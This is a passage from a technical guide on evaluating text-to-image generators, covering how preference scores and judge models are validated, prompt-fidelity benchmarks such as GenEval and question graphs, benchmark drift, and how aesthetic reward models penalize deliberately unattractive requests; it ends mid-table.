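HPDv3 also selected raters and image pairs for agreement. Candidate raters had to match a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Of the annotated pairs, only those with more than 95% confidence in the raters' verdict were used for training. This gives a cleaner signal about workmanship but excludes people with other tastes and discards the cases on which people differ.

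A majority vote can hide a serious objection. Suppose 100 people rate an image, of whom 20 belong to the group it depicts. If 18 of those 20 find it demeaning and 8 of the other 80 agree, only 26% object and the image passes. Majority voting works well enough for checks such as counting fingers, but for stereotypes and offensive content, an evaluator should recruit enough people from the groups depicted and report their answers separately.

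### Which judges catch which faults

A judge model can take new instructions for each fault, unlike a preference score. In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of grader on six perspectives: prompt match, safety, image quality, bias, composition and visualization. The first version, by Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), covers the first four and gives detailed results for each grader.

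Most of the test consists of pairs in which one image is better for a reason people can verify. For prompt match, the worse image has the wrong object, attribute, action, position or count. For safety, the researchers removed the one or two most toxic words from a harmful prompt and generated an image from each version. They also painted over the offending part of sexual images. For image quality, they distorted faces, hands or objects, or blurred the picture.

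In the bias test, the judge sees images of people of varying age, race, gender, nationality and religion, and rates how likely each is to hold a given job. The test covers 80 occupations, and a similar one covers 60 fields of study. An unbiased judge should give everyone the same score, so the test measures how often two people's scores differ by less than a threshold.

| Grader | Prompt match | Safety | Safety, ties counted as errors | Image quality | Equal scores in the bias test |
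|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1% | 41.3% | 18.8% | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 89.6% | 31.0% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 38.7% | 24.9% | 81.8% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 100.0% | 35.3% | 98.7% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 67.0% | 97.6% | 26.5% | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 95.1% | 13.1% | 96.7% | 55.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9% | 78.9% | 13.4% | 70.4% | 57.7% |
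| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.8% | 50.2% | 24.8% | 51.6% | 83.7% |

These figures leave out ties, except in the fourth column and the bias test. On prompt match, HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, narrowly beat every judge model. However, small gaps deserve little weight, because Claude 3 Opus's result rises to 57.1% when ties count as errors, which is impossible if both figures describe the same answers.

On safety, the preference scores did worse than chance. Judging by its two safety figures, PickScore chose the unsafe image in about half of all pairs and the safe one in 37%. A score that rewards prompt match tends to favor the unsafe image if it compares both images with the original harmful request, because the unsafe image fits that request better.

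GPT-4o scored 100% on safety because it chose the safe image in every pair where it preferred one, but it rated the two images about equally in roughly 65% of the pairs. Those ties matter more than the perfect score to an evaluator trying to count harmful images.

The bias test is informative only for judges that can tell good images from bad ones, since a judge that gives every image the same score would get a perfect result. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, gave equal scores most often but was close to guessing on everything else.

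Chen and colleagues also checked whether a judge's feedback helps in training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on the choices of six judges and had people rank the results. For prompt match, the version trained on HPSv2.1 came first, with an average rank of 2.35, followed by GPT-4o's with 2.50. For safety, the version trained on Gemini Ultra came first with 1.64, and HPSv2.1's came last with 2.39. A judge that is good at prompt match can therefore be a poor choice for safety. These results broadly agree with the pair tests.

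Some judges' accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. InternVL-Chat-V1.5, an open model, picked the better match 75.8% of the time when that image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Its accuracy was 27.6% when it rated images from 0 to 5 and 75.8% when it rated them from 0 to 10. The commercial models varied much less. The open models generally did better when they rated images with words such as "poor" and "good" than with numbers. In pairwise comparisons, it is best to run each pair in both orders.

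### Errors that remain in newer judges

The judges in that table date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are better. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) tests judges on generated images, image edits, answers that mix text with images, and reasoning about images. Gemini 3 Pro picked the better response 75–80% of the time, depending on the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 66–75% of the time, GPT-4o 59%, and people more than 90%. Accuracy also varies greatly within a task. On reasoning questions from V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, judges picked the better response only 30–52% of the time.

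Trouble with small details fits more recent results from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

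An automated grader also has to perceive visual details accurately. It may correctly interpret an instruction to count the fingers and still miscount them, and a longer explanation of its verdict doesn't show that it perceived the hand correctly. Asking the question several times in different words will expose some of these errors, but not those the grader makes every time. People can then check the images on which its answers differ.

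Judge models are known to be weak at assessing anatomy. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) used images of a posed 3D human body, half with normal joints and half with impossible ones. People could easily tell them apart, and the judge models did clearly worse. These models are older than those in Kelly's study, so the size of the gap may have changed.

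Parthasarathy and colleagues also asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images on six qualities and overall. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. On the overall comparison, kappa with the AI researchers was 0.176 for GPT-4o and 0.164 for PickScore. GPT-4o's highest kappa on any single quality was 0.229, for whether the requested objects were present. On a subset of the pairs, college students' ratings had a kappa of 0.34 to 0.70 with the AI researchers', depending on the quality. The judge models' overall kappas are low, and the students came much closer to the AI researchers, although Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that judge models align well with people overall.

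Judge models and people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. People's overall ratings correlated with every quality except whether the requested objects were present, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings depended strongly on those objects. So a judge that imitates overall human preference more closely may be worse at reporting that something is missing. An evaluator should ask about each fault separately rather than asking which image is better.

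### Detailed images and older scores

Older preference scores may also be unreliable for the detailed images that current generators produce. In 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argued that scores based on CLIP and BLIP penalize detail that the prompt doesn't mention. They approximate CLIP's score as:

score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the image)

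An image that follows a prompt completely can still score much lower than another that does the same, because it adds more detail. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information, and two images both show all of it. The plain image adds 2 units of its own and scores 4/√(4 × 6), or 0.82. The detailed one adds 12 and scores 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50.

To test this, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts and generated a new image from each expanded prompt. They counted the new image as better than the one the Pick-a-Pic user had chosen. CLIP scored the new image higher in 52.8% of cases, ImageReward in 58.0%, HPSv2 in 71.6% and PickScore in 75.4%. Their own scoring models, trained on such images, did so in 100%.

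However, the experiment was set up to rank the new images first, without people voting on them. On pairs that Pick-a-Pic users had judged, the best of the new scores predicted 66.4% of the choices, while PickScore predicted 74.8%. The formula gives a good reason to distrust CLIPScore on elaborate images. The experiment doesn't show how often people prefer the extra detail, and a user who asked for a plain icon probably wouldn't prefer it.

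A judge can avoid part of this problem by grading prompt match and image quality separately. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained two small judges, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, to do this. For each image, DynEval writes questions about what the prompt requires and about the objects in the picture, then grades the image on each question from 1 to 5. Across 11 benchmarks, its grades correlated better overall with human judgments than existing evaluators' grades did.

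Marjit and colleagues trained their judge without human ratings. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, produced all 250,000 training examples. This makes the judge cheap to build and run, but the judge probably also misses problems that the larger model misses, and more examples from the same source wouldn't fix that.

### Validating a judge on a small sample

An evaluator can test a judge model by comparing its ratings with people's on a few hundred images. The comparison should use the same kinds of prompts, generators and faults as the evaluation, since a judge with a good average on a public benchmark may still do poorly on any one of them.

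1. Choose one fault and write a yes-or-no question about it, such as "Is any object named in the prompt missing?"
2. Draw about 200 images at random. Have two people label each one independently, without seeing the judge's answers, and calculate how often they agree.
3. Have the two people settle their differences by looking again. If the question is about offense, keep the different answers instead.
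4. Run the judge on the same images, then repeat with the question reworded.
5. Compare the judge's answers with the final human labels. If you change the judge's instructions afterwards, test the new version on fresh images.

Suppose the people find a missing object in 40 of 200 images, and the judge gives these answers:

| | Judge: object missing | Judge: nothing missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
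| People: object missing | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| People: nothing missing | 6 | 154 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the people on 24 + 154 = 178 images, or 89%. That sounds good, but a judge that always answered "nothing missing" would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The people report a missing object in 20% of images and the judge in 15%. If their answers were unrelated, both would report one in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of images, and neither would in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. Chance agreement is therefore 71%. Observed agreement is 89%, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.62. The judge that always answers "nothing missing" gets a kappa of 0.

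Whether 0.62 is good enough depends partly on how well the two people agreed before they settled their differences. If their kappa was 0.65, the question is hard or vague, and a better judge may not help until someone rewrites the question. If it was 0.90, the judge is missing things people see easily.

The table also separates two kinds of error that kappa combines. The judge caught 24 of the 40 faulty images (60%) and raised a false alarm on 6 of the 160 good ones (3.75%). The 60% is uncertain because it is based on only 40 images, and its 95% confidence interval is about 45% to 74%. If a fault is rare, a random sample of 200 images may contain hardly any examples. The evaluator then needs a second sample, from prompts likely to produce the fault, to estimate what share of cases the judge catches.

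These error rates can correct the judge's results on a larger set:

true fault rate ≈ (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of faults caught − false-alarm rate)

If the judge flags 15% of 10,000 new images, the estimated share with omissions is (0.15 − 0.0375) / (0.60 − 0.0375), or 20%. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new images. A better generator may omit only small objects in crowded scenes, where the judge catches fewer than 60% of omissions, so the corrected estimate would still be too low. Before using the judge to rank two generators, the evaluator should label a sample from each and calculate the judge's error rates separately.

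## Checking whether the image shows what was asked

Poor prompt fidelity is the easiest of the five failures to check, because the image can be compared directly with the prompt. Anyone who asked for a red bicycle against a blue door can look for the bicycle, the door and the two colors. Evaluators need an automatic method to check thousands of images, and the main methods differ in how finely they divide the prompt.

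### From one similarity score to object detection

The simplest method doesn't divide the prompt at all. CLIPScore compares the list of numbers that CLIP produces for the prompt, u, with the list for the image, v:

similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

CLIPScore is hard to interpret. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a score of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. The score also doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing from the image.

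*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) instead uses an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it recognizes and names it. Its 553 prompts follow templates such as "a photo of a [color] [object]" and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, color, position, and two objects in different colors. For counting, the detector must find exactly the requested number of objects. For position, GenEval compares the centers of the boxes. For color, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with gray and uses CLIP to assign a color name. An image passes only if everything requested is correct, and the overall score is the average of the six pass rates.

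GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. CLIPScore, with a pass mark tuned separately for each task, agreed with annotators on 80%. GenEval's overall advantage was small, but on counting it was 22 percentage points. GenEval also reports why each image failed, such as showing two dogs instead of three. Its main limitation is that its detector recognizes only 80 kinds of object and can't check actions, moods or text.

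### Lists of questions

A list of questions can cover almost anything a prompt mentions. In Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, a language model reads the prompt and writes the questions, along with the answers a correct image would give. A second language model tries to answer them from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. A third model then answers the remaining questions from the image:

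fidelity = number of correct answers / number of questions

TIFA's questions for the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" include "Is the dog wet?" and "What is the dog doing?" TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings of how well images matched their prompts, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) later found that TIFA and similar methods did not significantly outperform simple scores like CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of errors that generators had made naturally. The models that answered the questions were weak by current standards, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Still, it suggests that a detailed list of questions is of little use if the model answering them can't detect those details in the image.

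The questions can be faulty too. TIFA writes two questions for each element of the prompt, so it may count the same fact twice by asking "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" When human experts checked the questions for 30 prompts, Cho and colleagues found that only 65.4% of TIFA's questions were unique. A model would also answer that an image contained no motorcycle, then answer yes when asked whether the motorcycle was blue.

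### Question graphs

Cho and colleagues solved this by arranging the questions in a graph that records which depend on which. "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on its parent question, "Is there a motorcycle?", so the program skips the color question if the answer to the parent is no. Each question covers a single fact, and in the same check of 30 prompts, 97.5% of the questions were unique.

Given the prompt "A red bicycle with a wicker basket leaning against a blue door in the rain," a generator might get everything right except that it draws a motor scooter instead of the bicycle. A judge model working through a flat list of questions may answer the ones about the bicycle by looking at the scooter.

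| Question | Parent | Flat list | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a bicycle? | None | No | No |
| 2. Is the bicycle red? | 1 | Yes | No, because 1 failed |
| 3. Does the bicycle have a basket? | 1 | Yes | No, because 1 failed |
| 4. Is the basket made of wicker? | 3 | Yes | No, because 3 failed |
| 5. Is there a door? | None | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Is the door blue? | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Is the bicycle leaning against the door? | 1 and 5 | Yes | No, because 1 failed |
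| 8. Is it raining? | None | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 7/8 = 0.875 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

The graph column follows the rule in Arena-T2I Hard, where failing a parent question also fails every question that depends on it. The original rule, as described in *CRAFT* (2025), is milder because it leaves skipped questions out of the total. The scooter image then gets 3 of the 4 remaining questions right and scores 0.75. Under GenEval's all-or-nothing rule, it would score 0. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the scoring rule.

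Because a missing object also fails the questions that depend on it, it lowers the score more when the prompt describes it in more detail. This is usually reasonable, because people tend to describe what they care about. But the penalty also depends on how the question writer draws the graph. If question 3 were "Is there a basket?", with no parent, the same image would score 5/8, or 0.625.

### Benchmarks that drift and saturate

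A benchmark is saturated when the best generators all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. GenEval became saturated, but its own scores did not show this. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments on images from eight generators and compared them with GenEval's verdicts.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Difference (points) |
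|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

GenEval scored the generators of its time accurately but increasingly underrated later ones, a problem Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. Its detector was trained on ordinary photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs around them. Newer generators draw tables in other ways, so the detector may miss them. Drift also changed the ranking. People rated the Gemini model best, but GenEval put it below Qwen-Image and Bagel. When the generators received expanded versions of the prompts, the Gemini model's human score rose to 96.7%, leaving almost no room to measure further improvement.

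An audit in *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a generator while it makes an image, also suggests that GenEval marks some correct images as wrong. GPT-5.5 checked 227 of the method's images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged that 190 (83.7%) met the requirements. The audit left out images that GenEval had accepted, so it couldn't find any that GenEval had accepted by mistake. Researchers still publish GenEval scores, though *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports them alongside GenEval 2 scores and cautions that detector errors can penalize correct images.

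GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows," each with 3 to 10 details to get right. The best generator in the human study, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of the details right but only 35.8% of the prompts completely right. Most of that gap arises because a single wrong detail makes the whole prompt count as wrong. A generator that got each detail right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 62% of the prompts with 3 details completely right, 20% of those with 10, and 38% overall.

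For automatic scoring, Kamath and colleagues ask a judge model one question per detail and use the probability it assigns to the correct answer. They then take the geometric mean of these N probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

A single failure lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. With four details at 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.54. The method, called Soft-TIFA, ranks a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a method that asks a single question about the whole prompt. Its score should not be read as a success rate, because it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6%, while people found only 31.0% of that generator's images completely right.

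Replacing the detector with a judge model doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues tried three versions of the Qwen judge, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With the single-question method, each version agreed well with people about generators older than itself and less well about newer ones. Asking about one detail at a time reduced this decline, but Kamath and colleagues expect it could still appear over a longer period.

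Small differences on these benchmarks may also be due to chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, the GenEval 2 score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt reduces these to 0.6 and 1.2 points. Papers often report gains of two or three points, which a single image per prompt can't reliably establish.

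### Arena-T2I Hard

Template prompts are also unlike what people type. Ban and colleagues built Arena-T2I Hard, released in June 2026, from 310 prompts that users had entered on Arena between January and March of that year. They chose very long prompts that yielded many questions about the image. The prompts average about 430 words, compared with about 70 for DPG-Bench, an earlier benchmark known for long prompts. Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into a graph of about 30 yes-or-no questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for images from 11 commercial generators.

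The table gives the average share of questions passed. For comparison, it includes the same generators' scores from the same judge on DPG-Bench and on the prompts that Cho and colleagues published with their question graphs (DSG).

| Generator | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | DSG | Position in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 0.934 | 8 |
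| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 0.942 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 0.914 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.954 | 0.917 | 21 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 0.954 | 0.921 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 0.959 | 0.938 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.961 | 0.928 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.947 | 0.913 | 22 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 0.837 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 42 |

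A saturated test can miss large differences between generators. Ten of the 11 generators score between 0.947 and 0.970 on DPG-Bench, but the same ten range from 0.609 to 0.855 on the new benchmark, which has harder prompts. Imagen 4 Ultra, for example, is nearly level with Nano Banana Pro on DPG-Bench but 17.5 points behind on the new benchmark.

Even the best generator misses a lot when a prompt is this detailed. One user asked for a full-body portrait of a woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specific wording, and lip and nose rings. Nano Banana Pro failed about 17 of the 74 questions for that prompt, including those about the pupils, the tattoo and the lip ring. The generators differed most on text. On the 21 prompts mainly about text, scores ranged from 0.471 for HunyuanImage 3.0 to 0.906 for Nano Banana Pro.

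Ban and colleagues checked the judge against a person's answers to 1,810 questions about images for 100 other Arena prompts. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 93.0% of them and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model they used for training, on 91.9%. Always answering yes would have been right about 70% of the time. The images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a much weaker generator than those in the table, so the judge's accuracy on the leaderboard's images could differ.

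They also had GPT-5.4 write a second set of questions, to see whether the ranking depended on Gemini 3 Pro's choices. On the 243 prompts where both sets worked, every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991 for the generators' averages, but on individual prompts it averaged only 0.67. The benchmark is therefore much better at ranking generators overall than at identifying the best one for a particular prompt. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge for both sets, so the check didn't test whether a Google judge favors Google's generators.

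### Helping the judge to measure

Some requirements are too exact for a judge to verify by looking. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 prompts with such requirements, such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. For the compass, the paper's program extends the needle with a line, outlines the sun and calculates whether the line meets the sun. For the dice, it draws a box around each one, so the judge only has to read one die at a time.

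On 117 questions that needed such measurements, the judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time with the boxes and lines. If the program can't place the boxes and lines correctly after several attempts, it drops the prompt from that generator's results. Weak generators have more prompts dropped, which probably makes them look better than they are, because an object the program can't locate may be badly drawn.

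Nano Banana Pro came first among the image generators, getting everything right on 23.9% of the prompts. GPT Image 2.5 did so on 14.9%. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT Image 2.5's score rose to 33.0%, mostly because the language model worked out the computations and the text in advance. An evaluator comparing two services should find out whether either of them rewrites prompts, because the score reflects both the rewriter and the generator.

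### Whether arena rank predicts fidelity

The table in Ban and colleagues' paper, taken as a whole, supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. They conclude that a high arena ranking doesn't predict fidelity, and that voters sometimes value an image's looks over how well it follows the prompt. Their clearest example is Recraft V4, which ranks 29th in the arena and fourth on fidelity.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With n generators, and d as the difference between a generator's two ranks:

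rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

When the 11 generators are ranked from 1 to 11 on each measure, the squared differences between their ranks sum to 76.5, which gives a rank correlation of 0.65. Recraft alone contributes 36 of that sum, and without it the correlation is 0.79. The generator with the better arena position also had the better fidelity score in 40 of the 54 pairs that weren't tied. Arena position therefore helps predict fidelity, but 11 generators are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.65 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

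Most of the agreement comes from the two ends of the table. The three generators with the highest arena ratings are also the three best on fidelity, and the lowest-rated is the worst. The other seven have arena ratings between 1109 and 1152, so voters would choose the highest-rated of these over the lowest-rated only 56% of the time. Among them, the rank correlation is about −0.3. An evaluator can reasonably expect a generator with a large arena lead to follow prompts better, but should ignore a small lead.

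The mismatches could also be due to prompt length rather than taste. Arena ratings come from all kinds of prompts, and half of those in Ban and colleagues' random sample of 10,000 were under about 400 characters. The prompts in Arena-T2I Hard average 2,522 characters, and Recraft V4 may do better on long prompts than on short ones. To separate this from voters' preference for looks, researchers would have to compare votes and fidelity on the same images.

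Hu, Bell and Zheng report the opposite for GenOlympiad, whose scores correlate strongly with those from three arenas. Nano Banana Pro is an exception, since it leads their benchmark by a wide margin but ranks only in the middle of the arenas. Fidelity and attractiveness diverged more clearly when they tested language models that draw by writing code for a web page. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, got 40.5% of the prompts completely right, well ahead of every image generator, but a judge model rated the beauty of its pictures at 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT Image 2.5.

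Evidence from training also suggests that preference and fidelity overlap. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 without any human choices between images. A language model altered each image's caption so that it no longer fitted, for example by changing "inside" to "outside", and the generator learned to associate the image with its true caption rather than the altered one. On one standard set of prompts, its images beat the original generator's 74.6% of the time according to PickScore and 70.2% according to HPSv2.

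Much of that gain came from an earlier stage, which trained the generator on a million good images with their captions. That stage alone produced win rates of 69.1% on PickScore and 63.3% on HPSv2, so learning to reject wrong captions added about 6 and 7 points respectively. These win rates are based on predicted preferences, not people's votes. Still, the experiment shows that better prompt matching can raise preference scores, so a high score is some evidence that the image matches the prompt, except when the prompt asks for something most people find ugly.

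### Training for fidelity and looks together

Raising a preference score does not reliably improve fidelity. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, its fidelity fell. Training it on the question graph alone raised fidelity by 8% but did not improve either PickScore or HPSv3.

The obvious remedy is to add the two rewards together, but they have different scales. The reinforcement learning used here rewards an image for beating the average of its group, the 24 images made for the same prompt. If preference scores vary by 2 points within the group and fidelity by only 0.1, the sum is almost entirely a preference score. Ban and colleagues therefore normalize each reward within the group before adding:

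A_k(i, j) = (r_k(i, j) − mean_k(i)) / (sd_k(i) + ε)

A(i, j) = sum over rewards k of w_k × A_k(i, j)

Here r_k(i, j) is reward k for image j of prompt i, and mean_k(i) and sd_k(i) are that reward's average and standard deviation over the prompt's images. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and w_k is the weight of reward k, which was 1 for both rewards. The total A(i, j) determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the image.

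If an image's fidelity is 0.1 above the group's average and its preference score is 1 point below, a plain sum gives 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so training discourages the image. With the standard deviations given above, the normalized sum is 0.1/0.1 − 1/2 = +0.5, so training encourages it.

On FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from 2024, training on PickScore alone lowered fidelity by 1.1%, and training on fidelity alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on the sum of the two normalized rewards raised PickScore by 3.5% and fidelity by 10.5%, compared with a 6.8% fidelity gain from training on fidelity alone.

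The trained generators' scores on Arena-T2I Hard show a similar advantage for the combination, but a less consistent effect of preference scores.

| Reward used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| Four preference rewards together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore and question graph | 0.405 | 0.529 |

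HPSv3 lowered fidelity on one generator and raised it slightly on the other. A developer therefore can't assume either effect and has to measure fidelity before and after training. Combining four preference rewards also didn't help much, probably because they all miss the same errors.

The normalization may matter less than one would expect from the formula. The version trained with it had a 51.3% win rate against a version trained on a plain weighted sum, which could be chance with 1,000 prompts. The rule that a failed parent fails its dependents had a larger effect, since a version trained without it had a 45.8% win rate against the full method. Replacing the prompt's own questions with 15 general ones, such as whether the key objects are present, led to a 3.4-point drop.

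The fidelity gains could partly come from training on questions similar to the benchmark's, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote both sets. Human votes are better evidence. Across 1,899 votes comparing the combined version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with six alternatives, people preferred the combined version's images 64.1% of the time. It won 55.9% of votes against the generator before any of this training and 56.2% against the version trained on PickScore alone.

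## Checking whether general taste overrides the request

Following the prompt more closely often raises an image's preference score, but not when most people dislike what the prompt asks for. A user may want a badly blurred skier, a street in clashing colors or a grieving face. Most people would prefer a sharp, cheerful image, even though it ignores the request. Ordinary fidelity tests rarely include such prompts. By adding some, an evaluator can find out whether a generator follows the request or general taste when the two conflict, and which of them a score rewards.

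### A test with unattractive requests

Guo, Qian and colleagues built a test of this kind in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026). They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and rewrote each to request features that people usually dislike, such as heavy blur, deep shadow, clashing colors or a chaotic composition. Each generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. A language model picked the image that better fitted the rewritten caption, and its choice counted as correct. The researchers removed ties, then checked whether each reward model scored the correct image higher for the rewritten caption.

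| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% | 0.385 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| HPS (first version) | Yes | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| BLIP | No | 96.5% | 0.888 |

HPSv3 predicts ordinary human choices better than the other main scores, but it did worst here. It usually gave the conventional image a higher score, even though the prompt described the other one.

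The percentages overstate how well the other scorers did, because the image made from the rewritten caption was the correct answer in most pairs. If it were correct in 285 pairs out of 300, a program that always chose it, without looking at either image, would be right 95% of the time. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes this advantage. It is the probability that a scorer favors the unattractive image more strongly in a random pair where that image is correct than in a random pair where the conventional image is correct. A program that always gives the same answer gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

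By this measure, CLIP and BLIP respond to what the prompt requests, and HPSv2.1 barely does. But AUROC is less precise than it looks, because it depends heavily on the few pairs in which the conventional image is correct. With 15 such pairs, HPSv3's AUROC of 0.385 would be uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction, so HPSv3 might be no worse than guessing.

PickScore and HPSv2.1 are based on CLIP, and ImageReward on BLIP, so training on preferences seems to have weakened an ability the original models had. The comparison is less informative about HPSv3, which has a different base model.

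### Taste or poor vision

A score could fail this test because it favors attractive images or because it can't detect whether the image is blurred. Su and colleagues argue for the second explanation, at least in part. They find that popular reward models are poor at visual reasoning, and that standard ways of protecting a model's existing abilities during fine-tuning either fail to preserve its visual understanding or reduce its accuracy on preferences too much. They instead train on pairs that share one image but have different prompts, so the model has to identify which prompt the image satisfies and can't rely on the image's attractiveness.

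Guo and colleagues ran a test with emotions that helps distinguish the two explanations. They used Google's Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people, then edited each picture to make the person angry, fearful or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. Each scorer then compared the happy version with an edited one, given a prompt describing the negative emotion.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
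|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

A scorer that couldn't recognize anger would be right about half the time. HPSv3 scored the happy face higher in 81% of the anger pairs, so it must have detected some difference between the images and scored the wrong one higher. For one face, it gave the happy version 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the fearful one 10.6. However, the happy image was always the original and the others were always edits, so small editing flaws could account for part of the gap. Making half of the happy faces by editing angry originals would remove this doubt.

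An evaluator can also separate taste from poor vision by scoring both images under both prompts. Let B be the blurred image and S the sharp one:

response to the request = [r(B, blur prompt) − r(S, blur prompt)] − [r(B, plain prompt) − r(S, plain prompt)]

Suppose the sharp image scores 12 and the blurred one 4 under the plain prompt, and they score 11 and 8 under the prompt that asks for blur. The first bracket is 8 − 11 = −3 and the second is 4 − 12 = −8, so the response is −3 − (−8) = 5. The request shifts the score 5 points toward the blurred image, but this is less than the general 8-point penalty for blur, so the sharp image still scores higher. A response near 0 would mean that the request had almost no effect on the comparison. Subtracting within each bracket also cancels any constant that a prompt adds to the scores of both images.

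### Generators before and after aesthetic training

For generators, Guo and colleagues counted a success when the language model judged that the image made from the rewritten caption fitted that caption better than the image made from the original caption did. This test is easy to pass, since any advantage counts, however small.

| Generator for comparison | Success | Version trained for preference or looks | Success |
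|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56.0% | DanceFlux | 36.3% |
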